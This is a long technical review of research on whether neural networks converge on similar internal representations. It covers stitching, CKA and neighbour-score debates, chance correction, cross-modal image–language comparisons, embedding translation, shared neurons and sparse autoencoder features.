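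Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and found that they could join image networks trained on different photograph collections, more easily at early layers than at late ones. Others doubted that networks had much in common internally, partly because of how they measured similarity. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the same layer. It was 99.3% of the time when they used CKA, but only 1% to 15% of the time with the measures based on canonical correlation that earlier studies had used. CKA between networks also rose towards 1 as the layers were made wider. Networks trained on 10 and on 100 categories of picture had similar early layers but different late ones. The difference in late layers matters for the intended concept because people usually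 attach a linear head to a late layer.

Bansal and colleagues then joined pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found almost no penalty at any layer, for several architectures. The same was true of networks trained on separate sets of pictures. When they joined a network trained on labelled pictures to one trained without labels, the penalty was at most 3%, although CKA between their layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 pictures improved when they replaced its early layers with those of a network trained on 25,000. The early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well for sorting pictures into ten categories as those of a network trained on all ten. At least the early half of a network seems to depend more on the pictures than on the labels.

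Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the connecting layer joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another, although these layers ought to represent different things. They suspect that the connecting layer finds a representation that happens to give similar results, rather than recovering the one that the later layers expect. If so, a low penalty mainly shows that a simple layer can extract what the task requires, and it is no evidence about a concept that the task's labels never distinguish.

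### Better networks look more alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether networks become more similar as they improve, as their theoretical arguments predict. They measured the quality of 78 image models, from small to very large, on 19 classification tasks. For each task they trained a linear head on the frozen model, and counted the task as solved if the model did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. They then compared the models' representations of 1,000 photographs of places, using the mutual neighbour score with k = 10. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

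People labelled the pictures in these tasks, so the models that resemble each other most are also the ones from which linear heads can recover the most human categories. That is encouraging, but 60 of the 78 models were ResNets trained by similar methods, on dozens of picture collections that included many synthetic ones. A network trained on synthetic images may well be both bad at classifying photographs and unlike the others, in which case differences in training data would explain part of the trend.

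Huh and colleagues' more surprising comparison was between image models and language models, which are never given the same kind of input. They gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, then measured how closely each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They measured language ability by how well a model predicted 4 million word pieces of web text.

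The scores rose roughly in a straight line with language ability across three families of language models. Better image models also scored higher against language models. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours in ten. That is about 16 times the simple chance level, but picking the best of many layer pairs raises the score even for unrelated models, which later studies tried to correct for. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity obscured by noise or poor similarity with major differences still to explain.

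Some of the variation fits their explanation that the score depends on how much information the pictures and captions share. Scores rose when they replaced short captions with more detailed ones. CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text, scored higher than the others, and its score fell after further training on labelled pictures alone. Language models that were more similar to a strong image model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. However, all of these results could simply mean that bigger models are better at everything.

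The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, and the trend was very weak. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also compares how networks place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which networks don't need to place similarly. To check, they used CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks, and varied the number of neighbours. The trend was clear for small neighbourhoods and faded as they widened towards all 1,024 items. So the models are increasingly similar in which few captions or pictures they place close together, with much less sign of similarity in the overall layout. This is a significant limit for teaching concepts, because "animal" and "man-made" divide the whole space, and a linear head needs that large-scale layout to be right.

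None of these scores directly tests for human concepts. They are computed without labels, and two networks could share every neighbour because both group pictures by some statistical regularity that people have no word for. This is less likely in the comparison with captions, since people wrote them, but the score still doesn't show which of their concepts produced the 1.6 shared neighbours.

Joining an image model to a language model gives some functional evidence that their representations are similar. Merullo and colleagues connected the two with a single linear layer, and the combination was good at describing pictures and answering questions about them. The training did use human descriptions, but a linear map was enough to make the image model's representation usable by a network that had learned only from text.

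### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange the same kind of inputs in the same way, it should be possible to match the arrangements without knowing which points correspond, just as one can overlay two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* on text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's lists into another's. It receives a million lists from each model, but never lists from both models for the same passage.

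The translator is itself a small neural network, and four requirements shape its training:

- Translated lists must look like genuine ones to a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- Converting a list to the shared form and back must recover it.
- Translating a list to the other model and back must also recover it.
- Translation must preserve the similarities between pairs of passages.

Jha and colleagues then translated the lists for 8,192 new passages at a time and checked whether the nearest genuine list belonged to the same passage. For pairs of models built on different base networks, the nearest list was the right one in 82% to 100% of cases. Comparing the lists without translation gave 0%. A standard matching algorithm also scored 0%, even though it was given all the correct answers in shuffled order.

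This is stronger evidence than a similarity score of 0.16, because the shared structure must be detailed enough to single out one passage among thousands. But it covers a narrower case, since both models read English text and learn by similar objectives. Results were much weaker for CLIP, which learned partly from pictures. The best translation into CLIP's space found the right passage 35% of the time, and some almost never did. The method is also fragile. Jha and colleagues had to train from several random starts and keep the best, and removing any one of several parts of the training reduced accuracy to zero in the pair they tested.

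Their experiments with human labels are the most relevant to concepts. They translated the lists for tweets with topic labels and medical records with disease labels into another model's space, then looked for the label whose list was nearest. On tweets, translated lists did about as well as genuine ones, finding a correct topic 24% to 37% of the time when the two models were built on different base networks. On medical records, the ten nearest of about 2,700 disease descriptions included a correct one 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% when a single model embedded both records and descriptions. The translated lists for medical records were often close to the genuine ones on average, but even closer to a different patient's.

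The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, so these failures could come from the translator rather than from differences in how the models represent medicine. Either way, a translator trained on ordinary text was least reliable for specialised concepts, where a shared vocabulary would be most useful.

### Models of molecules and materials

People make or select the images and text that networks are trained on, so it would be valuable to see convergence in networks trained on other data. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins, including some ordinary language models. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others take the 3D position of every atom.

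Models with these different inputs represented small molecules in partly similar ways. Their CKNNA scores were lower than those between models with the same kind of input, but higher than the best scores Huh and colleagues had found between language and images. For proteins, the similarity between models that read sequences and models that read structures was almost twice as high as the similarity across input types for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors were more similar to the best model, even within families of related models.

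Some details complicate the idea that these models are converging on physical reality. Models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture trained on different data. The best model's training data included the collection that supplied the test materials, so part of the trend may arise because models that share its data are both more accurate on those materials and more like it. One model trained only on small molecules predicted their energies well but had a representation unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum that won't generalise as well, and a rival model did better on a broader test. Still, the result shows that good predictions on familiar inputs don't require the shared representation.

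Their results for unfamiliar inputs are more worrying. When they gave large molecules to models trained on materials, almost all the models predicted poorly, yet their representations scored as more similar than before on measures of overall geometry. The models had collapsed onto nearly the same representation, which left out the features needed to describe the new molecules. Several networks may therefore give the same answer about an unusual case because none of them represents what makes it unusual. A learner that asks a person only when its candidate rules disagree would not ask in such a case.

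## Retests with chance correction, larger samples and newer models

Two unrelated networks rarely score zero on a similarity measure. The chance level of CKA rises as networks get bigger, but that of the neighbour score doesn't. More capable language models are usually wider and deeper, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that greater width and greater depth can each make similarity appear to grow when it doesn't.

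### How size raises a score

Width matters because of the tables of dot products that CKA compares. Each table includes the dot product of every input with itself, which is large and positive whatever the network has learned. The dot products of different inputs shrink in comparison as the network gets wider, because long lists of unrelated numbers tend to be nearly at right angles to one another. Two wide networks therefore both produce tables with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts this as agreement. If each network gives every one of n inputs a list of d random numbers, then

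CKA from chance alone ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.11 for lists of 128 random numbers, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real representations are less spread out than random numbers, so their chance level is lower, but it tends to rise with width. The problem also affects networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove for one family of representations that, with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA climbs towards 1 as the networks widen, even if the true value is far below 1.

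Deeper networks tend to score higher by chance because researchers usually report the highest score from all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs between them. If the chance scores of those pairs were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still have more pairs to choose from. When Gröger and colleagues simulated networks of pure noise, the best pair of layers had a higher CKA in networks with 128 layers than in networks with two.

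### Correction by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by breaking the match between the two sets of inputs. For image models and language models, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. This is the observed score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, and use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
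3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times. Sort these 500 scores together with the observed one, from lowest to highest, and take the 476th as the threshold, τ. Fewer than 5% of the scores lie above it.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the observed score is below τ

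If the observed score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.067. With a threshold of 0.02, the same observed score gives a corrected score of 0.286. Shuffling breaks the match between pictures and captions but doesn't change either network's width, depth or the way it arranges its own inputs, so whatever remains after the correction should come from that match.

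Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues, with the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. Their 17 image models and 12 language models make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the ability of the language model, before and after the correction:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
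| Unbiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal entries | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After the correction, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so some similarity remains between the overall layouts of image and language models. The correction removes most of the evidence that this similarity grows as the models improve, but the growth in shared neighbours remains. A version of CKA that only responds to small distances showed no similarity after the correction, so the same inputs seem to be close together in both models, but not at the same distances. Comparisons of video and language models gave the same pattern, although small video models had low neighbour scores with every language model.

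Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships", a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say they found no evidence of wider convergence after correction, which is weaker than proving that it doesn't happen.

### Fifteen million pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the neighbour score measures local similarity when it uses only 1,024 inputs. In such a small collection, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it, and two models can agree on them simply because the collection contains no closer ones. In a larger collection, an image model may match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but the neighbour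 score counts them as a disagreement.

They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned pictures. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Many of the matches that remained in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

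Pairs of models of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the collections of one million and 15 million. The size of the collection alone therefore doesn't explain the fall between modalities. The score across modalities stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size.

That last result is the basis of their reply to Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, but the nearest 1% of a million pictures is 10,000 pictures, which is more like a category than a neighbourhood. They therefore argue that the "local" similarity that survived the correction was coarse similarity. The finding that stronger language models are more similar to image models also depends on measuring coarse similarity. In a collection of a million, the trend disappeared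 with k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection.

The reply is convincing about what k = 10 measures. But Koepke and colleagues describe the neighbour score and the CKA trend as both reflecting the same coarse overlap, which doesn't explain why shuffling removes most of the CKA trend and none of the trend in the neighbour score.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, used pictures from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, to retest the effect of collection size. As the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384, the median neighbour score of image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling cut the score by about a third for these image-language pairs, by about 14% for pairs of image models, and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Chance scores halve with each doubling. The median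 scores changed by at most 4% when they used 100 neighbours instead of ten and kept the ratio of neighbours to pictures the same.

So the neighbour score depends mostly on the share of the collection that counts as near, and two scores are comparable only if that share is the same. Shi and colleagues present this as a correction to Koepke and colleagues, because the fall in the score comes at least partly from measuring at a finer scale. The two papers conflict little, though, since Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger collection probes a finer scale. Both sets of results show that image and language models agree much less on fine distinctions than on coarse ones. In the COCO results, image models also disagree with one another at fine scales, but less than they disagree with language models.

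### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend with language ability continues in newer models, using 55 language models, the original 1,024 items and ten neighbours. They fitted a line to the older models and checked whether it predicted the scores of the newer ones, which beat the strongest older model on at least one test.

They judged the line by its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line did worse than guessing the average. The newer models' similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off. Leaving out models that were trained further after the basic next-word stage did not change this conclusion.

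The line fit somewhat better when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by commonsense sentence completion (R² = 0.30) or next-word prediction (R² = 0.49). These may be the fairer tests, because Huh and colleagues' theory is about models that get better at their training task, and next-word prediction is closest to what language models train on. But even this partial fit disappeared when Koepke and colleagues switched to corrected versions of RSA and CKA.

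Comparing language models with an image model that never changes could itself limit how high the similarity scores can go. This is less likely here because the scores levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues didn't test newer image models and newer language models together. They also found that similarity rose slightly with language ability for video and hardly at all for sound, possibly because the captions of the sound clips were very short.

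They also tested the assumption that each picture has exactly one caption, which the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues depends on. They used one collection with 11 generated captions for every picture and another with 12 generated pictures for every caption. Neighbour scores fell as they added more versions, even when they counted any version of the right item as a match. They regard this as a flaw in the score, because a low value could reflect either real disagreement or a difference in how densely the two modalities are sampled.

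### Joining up the whole collection

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison behind the Aristotelian hypothesis. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If one trend survives and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason. The paper therefore seeks a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances.

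They chose the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. It can be built by going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two unconnected groups. The tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the tree score is the share of these links that two networks have in common.

The five photographs from the earlier example show how this works. Network A, which sorts mostly by kind, places them at 1 (spaniel), 2 (wolfhound), 4 (cat), 8 (lorry) and 9 (ship). Network B, which sorts by size, has the cat at 1, spaniel at 2, wolfhound at 7, lorry at 9 and ship at 14. Both trees simply join each photograph to the next one along:

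- A: spaniel–wolfhound, wolfhound–cat, cat–lorry, lorry–ship
- B: cat–spaniel, spaniel–wolfhound, wolfhound–lorry, lorry–ship

They share two of four links, a score of 0.5, which is barely above the 0.4 expected by chance for five photographs. Chance is 2/n, so with 1,024 inputs it is only 0.002.

You and colleagues applied the shuffling correction and found that all 204 pairs of image and language models had tree scores above chance. The scores generally rose with model size. The tree score and the neighbour score ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods when we measure only which inputs go together.

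They then made both scores sensitive to distance. A shared link earned full credit only if it had the same length in both models, after they put the two on a common scale. Otherwise the credit was

credit = exp( −|ln(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ )

where τ is now a tolerance rather than a threshold. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model earns 39% of the credit. At that tolerance, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6%. Stricter rules were bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the growth with model size also faded as the rules got stricter, for neighbours and trees alike. The same thing happened with 143 pairs of video and language models.

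The numbers at τ = 0.1 are roughly what we would see if shared links typically differed in length by about a tenth. This isn't a serious failure for teaching concepts, because a linear head can compensate for linear stretches of that size.

The high correlation between the two scores is more of a problem, because it might mean they measure the same thing. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Three of the four links in network A are of this kind. Only cat–lorry connects the animals with the vehicles, and network B doesn't have it.

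Shi and colleagues examined 136 pairs of image and language models and found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. These links made up 84% to 85% of each tree, so most of the tree score necessarily repeated the neighbour score with k = 1. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but they could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. The tree results therefore support the claim that models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but they are weak evidence that bigger models share more of it.

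### One ordering for all the measures

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions mostly because they ask for different kinds of agreement. They arrange the kinds of agreement by strength, so that any two models that meet a stronger criterion also meet the weaker ones below it:

1. The same distance between every two inputs.
2. The same distances after a change of scale, which gives a CKA of 1.
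3. The same order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest, which gives a rank-based RSA of 1.
4. The same nearest neighbours, or the same spanning tree. Neither of these implies the other.

Mathematicians call such an ordering a lattice, because any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest one that both imply. The lattice representation hypothesis starts from the idea that what two models share is the whole set of criteria they meet. This idea is more a way of organizing results than a prediction, but it is useful. Huh and colleagues' claim of a single shared representation belongs at the top of the list, although their main evidence comes from the bottom.

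Two models could rank all distances in the same order but use different scales, for example if one exaggerated large distances. They would then have identical neighbours and trees but a CKA below 1. Shi and colleagues tested whether this explains the differences between image and language models. They fitted a straight line from one model's distances to the other's, and then allowed any rising curve instead. The curve explained about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, so the models put the distances in a different order, and a change of scale can't reconcile them.

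### Is the overall layout converging?

The dispute over CKA is the only one that different criteria can't fully explain. Gröger and colleagues found that the increase in CKA with model ability largely disappeared after chance correction, but Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can cause the disappearance.

Suppose a small language model's best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.30 with an image model and the threshold is 0.20, which gives a corrected score of 0.125. A larger model's best pair scores 0.36, but its threshold is 0.30, so its corrected score is only 0.086 and it appears less similar to the image model. That ranking would be fair if the threshold reflected the chance level of the layers that produced the best score. But the threshold tends to follow whichever layers have the highest chance level, and the best match may be elsewhere. Shuffling is therefore better suited to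 testing whether there is any similarity at all than to showing which of two models has more.

Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. For each family, they calculated a trend that is 1 if CKA rises with every step up in size and −1 if it falls with every step:

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
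| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. When the researchers compared fixed layers, either halfway through each model or at the end, the correction didn't change the trend's direction in any model family. They conclude that whether the overall layout converges "remains open".

Their own evidence is also limited, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Correcting each pair of layers separately before choosing the best one should have avoided the problem, but on LLaMA-1 it also reversed the trend, which they hadn't predicted. The results for unbiased CKA, whose chance level is zero for any single pair of layers, also conflict. Gröger and colleagues report that the correction lowered CKA's correlation with ability from 0.65 to −0.01, but in the four families it changed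 the trend by no more than 0.06. One calculation pools all the families and the other follows each family separately, so differences between families could explain some of the gap.

A less conspicuous result may matter more because it affects the neighbour score, the only measure whose growth survived every correction. The earlier studies clip extreme values in each representation before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layer of the BLOOMZ family, the trend for CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend for the neighbour score from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers one family at one depth, but if a routine step like clipping can decide whether larger models look more or less similar, the growth is less secure than the agreement between the studies suggests.

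### What separate training runs agree on

Another part of the lattice representation hypothesis is that training determines which criteria two independently trained models will reliably meet. Shi and colleagues prove this for two simple cases, one of which is directly relevant to linear heads.

A linear autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list, using only multiplication and addition. Applying an invertible linear map to the list doesn't stop the network from rebuilding the input, because the rebuilding step can undo the map. Which version of the list ordinary training produces therefore depends on the random starting weights, even with more data. In simulations, two runs trained this way never had similar enough neighbours, distances or CKA to pass, in 48 comparisons at each sample size and 500 with unlimited data. With a penalty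 on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards.

With or without the penalty, the runs also agreed reliably on the set of all scores that a linear head could give to the test inputs. Two networks can therefore appear dissimilar on every measure in this section even though a linear head could extract the same concepts from either.

The other proof covers two networks that both learn by pulling related inputs together but are trained with different formulas for measuring success. In the idealised case, they eventually agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. Agreement came slowly in simulations, where no pair of networks agreed fully after 268 million examples and 94 of 96 pairs agreed after 17 billion. The prediction failed when Shi and colleagues tested it on ordinary image networks with 500,000 pictures, and all 64 pairs disagreed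 even about nearest neighbours.

### Coarse categories or fine structure

The best evidence about what image and language models share comes from ImageNet, whose photographs people have sorted into 1,000 categories. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to caption the photographs, then compared the image model DINOv2 with 12 language models. They used the similarity between two image models given the same photographs as a ceiling. The similarity between DINOv2 and the language models reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA.

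The two measures differ because a few broad directions dominate CKA, while RSA depends on the order of all the distances. Koepke and colleagues showed this by keeping only the directions in which each representation varies most. With three directions, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA, the RSA between image and language models peaked at 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the remaining directions. Those directions contain more than noise, because adding them brought each model steadily closer to its own full representation. Both kinds of model therefore have detailed structure but organise it differently. The RSA figures are easier to trust than many others in this debate, because Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of RSA stays near zero however wide the networks are.

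Longer, more detailed captions raised similarity but didn't close the gap. Similarity levelled off at 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in short captions isn't the only cause of the gap.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap is largest where the structure is finest, but their numbers don't quite fit that conclusion. When they compared photographs only within the same category, which tests fine distinctions, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling. When they averaged each category into a single point, leaving only the coarse layout, RSA was 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 for pairs of image models, or about 84%. Both percentages are well above the 51% to 58% for all photographs together.

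With 1,000 categories of equal size, about 999 in every 1,000 pairs of photographs come from different categories. The weakest agreement therefore seems to be about where individual photographs belong in relation to other categories, such as whether a picture of a spaniel on a sofa is closer to pictures of sofas or to pictures of wolfhounds. The size of the gap also depends on the ceiling it is measured against. Two image models from different families had an RSA of about 0.82, and 0.55 is about two thirds of that.

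Attempts to match pictures with captions without any paired examples support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues on COCO, in which the right match ranked behind 15% of the candidates on average, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on matched pairs. Using only the shared geometry, a method can find roughly the right region but not the right item. When both models were text models, however, vec2vec usually found the exact passage.

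Image and language models therefore share coarse categories but only part of the finer structure. They agree best on broad concepts such as "animal" or "vehicle". This evidence gives little reason to expect them to share a concept that depends on how two features combine in a particular case, such as "the doctors agree". Image models may still have such concepts, since they agree with one another about much of the detail that language models arrange differently. Language models agree with one another even more closely, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 within categories. If people define a concept in words and then try to teach it to an image model, the similarity between the two kinds of model is a reason for optimism only when the concept is broad.

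## Matching individual features across networks

A similarity score for two whole representations does not show whether both networks have a particular concept, such as "wheel" or "the doctors agree". To find out, researchers look for parts of one network that respond to the same inputs as parts of another. The simplest part to compare is a neuron, or unit, which is one number in a layer's list of activations.

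### One neuron at a time

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight image models, including classifiers, models trained without labels and models that generate pictures. The method correlates every unit in one model with every unit in another across 1,600 generated pictures, and keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches. Merging duplicates typically left about 50 shared concepts, a small number for networks with thousands of units. They included things people have words for, such as heads, hands and the colour red, as well as contours and shading.

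Language models gave a similar picture. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, using 100 million tokens (word pieces) of text. They scored each neuron in one copy by its

excess correlation = average over the other four copies of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any unit of a randomly mixed layer)

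The mixed layers hold nearly the same information as the originals, but each of their units blends many neurons. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 in the original layers and 0.30 in the mixed ones, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal above 0.5, though they say that no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed (1.3%), compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. One was active in medical text, and another lowered the probability that the next token would be a year between 1700 and 2050.

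The copies shared an architecture and training data, which favours matching, so 1% to 4% is a low score. But it is weak evidence about how many concepts the networks share, because a network can spread a concept over many neurons. Suppose one network has a unit for each doctor's report, x₁ and x₂, and another has units for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A linear head can compute the same rules from either pair of units. But if the reports are independent and equally often positive and negative, no unit in one network correlates above 0.71 with a unit in the other. When units blend 100 features equally, the highest correlation is about 0.1.

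### Bigger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They paired models of similar size from different families and kept two neurons only if each was the other's best match. The number of matches grew as N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest language models have about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest. With α = 0.6, they would have about ten times as many matches, so the fraction of neurons with a match would be about a fifth as large.

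Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow steadily, so the trend comes from training rather than from having more neurons to choose among. The rule does not require a close match, so the counts are not comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for a limited number of neurons. Rank the features of the data by how much they help the network, and suppose that the usefulness of the r-th feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly some neuron isolates feature r from the others. The network maximises the sum of usefulness × ln(1 + s_r), and the total of all the s_r can't exceed a budget proportional to N. Then:

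1. At the best allocation, a little more budget is worth the same for every isolated feature, so usefulness / (1 + s_r) is constant.
2. It follows that 1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β, where r₀ is the rank at which isolation falls to zero.
3. Adding up s_r as far as r₀ gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β, which must equal the budget.
4. So r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

If β is 2, four times as many neurons isolate only twice as many features. The model can fit any exponent below 1, so the fit is a weak test. The model also predicts that matched neurons get cleaner with network size while the rest stay mixed, which agrees with the measurements. In image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images had one feature in common. The fraction of neurons that passed rose with size among matched neurons and fell among the others. Under this model, a concept that rarely helps prediction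 is unlikely to get its own neuron, though a linear head might still read it from a mixture.

Their most useful experiment for human concepts involved a single neuron. They picked a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and used it to select functions from a collection in several programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means the selection contains every JavaScript function and nothing else. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The matched neuron's activation alone almost reproduced a category that people had defined and that was already labeled in the collection. This is good evidence that some matched neurons correspond to human concepts. It is weak evidence that a concept chosen in advance will have a matched neuron, because the researchers started from one they already knew was selective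 for JavaScript.

### Dictionaries of features

Because networks mix features across neurons, many researchers now look for shared directions instead. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For a representation h, it computes

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The list z has one entry per feature, often many times more entries than h, and σ is a function that makes most of them zero and none negative. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so ĥ rebuilds h by adding up the directions of the active features, plus a constant c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

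|h − ĥ|² + α × (a penalty on having many or large entries in z)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards using few features. The popular TopK version instead keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Neither version refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that features that are rarely active, but together are enough to rebuild the input, will be meaningful.

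The features come without names, and there are far too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually get labels from a language model:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common. The description becomes the label.
3. Give a language model the label and a mixture of passages, and ask it to pick out those in which the feature is active, or those that mark the active words correctly.
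4. Score the label by how well these answers match the feature's real activity.

A good score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. The label may still not be the best description, since a broad label can score well on a narrow feature. The network also may not use the feature.

Comparing two networks then requires a link between their dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) creates this link during training by using a single list of feature values for all the models, with a separate decoder for each model that turns the list into that model's activations. A feature that helps reconstruct several models' activations is a candidate for a shared concept and needs no matching afterwards. However, using the same list for every model encourages shared features, so finding them this way is weaker evidence of shared concepts than finding that separately trained dictionaries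 agree.

### Same activations, different dictionaries

Feature dictionaries trained separately on the same network often differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order; only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired the features one to one so that their directions were as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back.

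By this standard the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. When nine dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%.

The unshared features weren't just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a representation, not a list of the features a network "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

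Overlap depended a good deal on the choice of tool, rising with longer training and falling as dictionaries grew. Older designs, which penalise the total size of the entries in z, were more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of the older kind had found more than 90% of features in common. When a feature of one network has no counterpart in another network's dictionary, the second network may still represent the concept, since a second dictionary for the first network might have missed it too.

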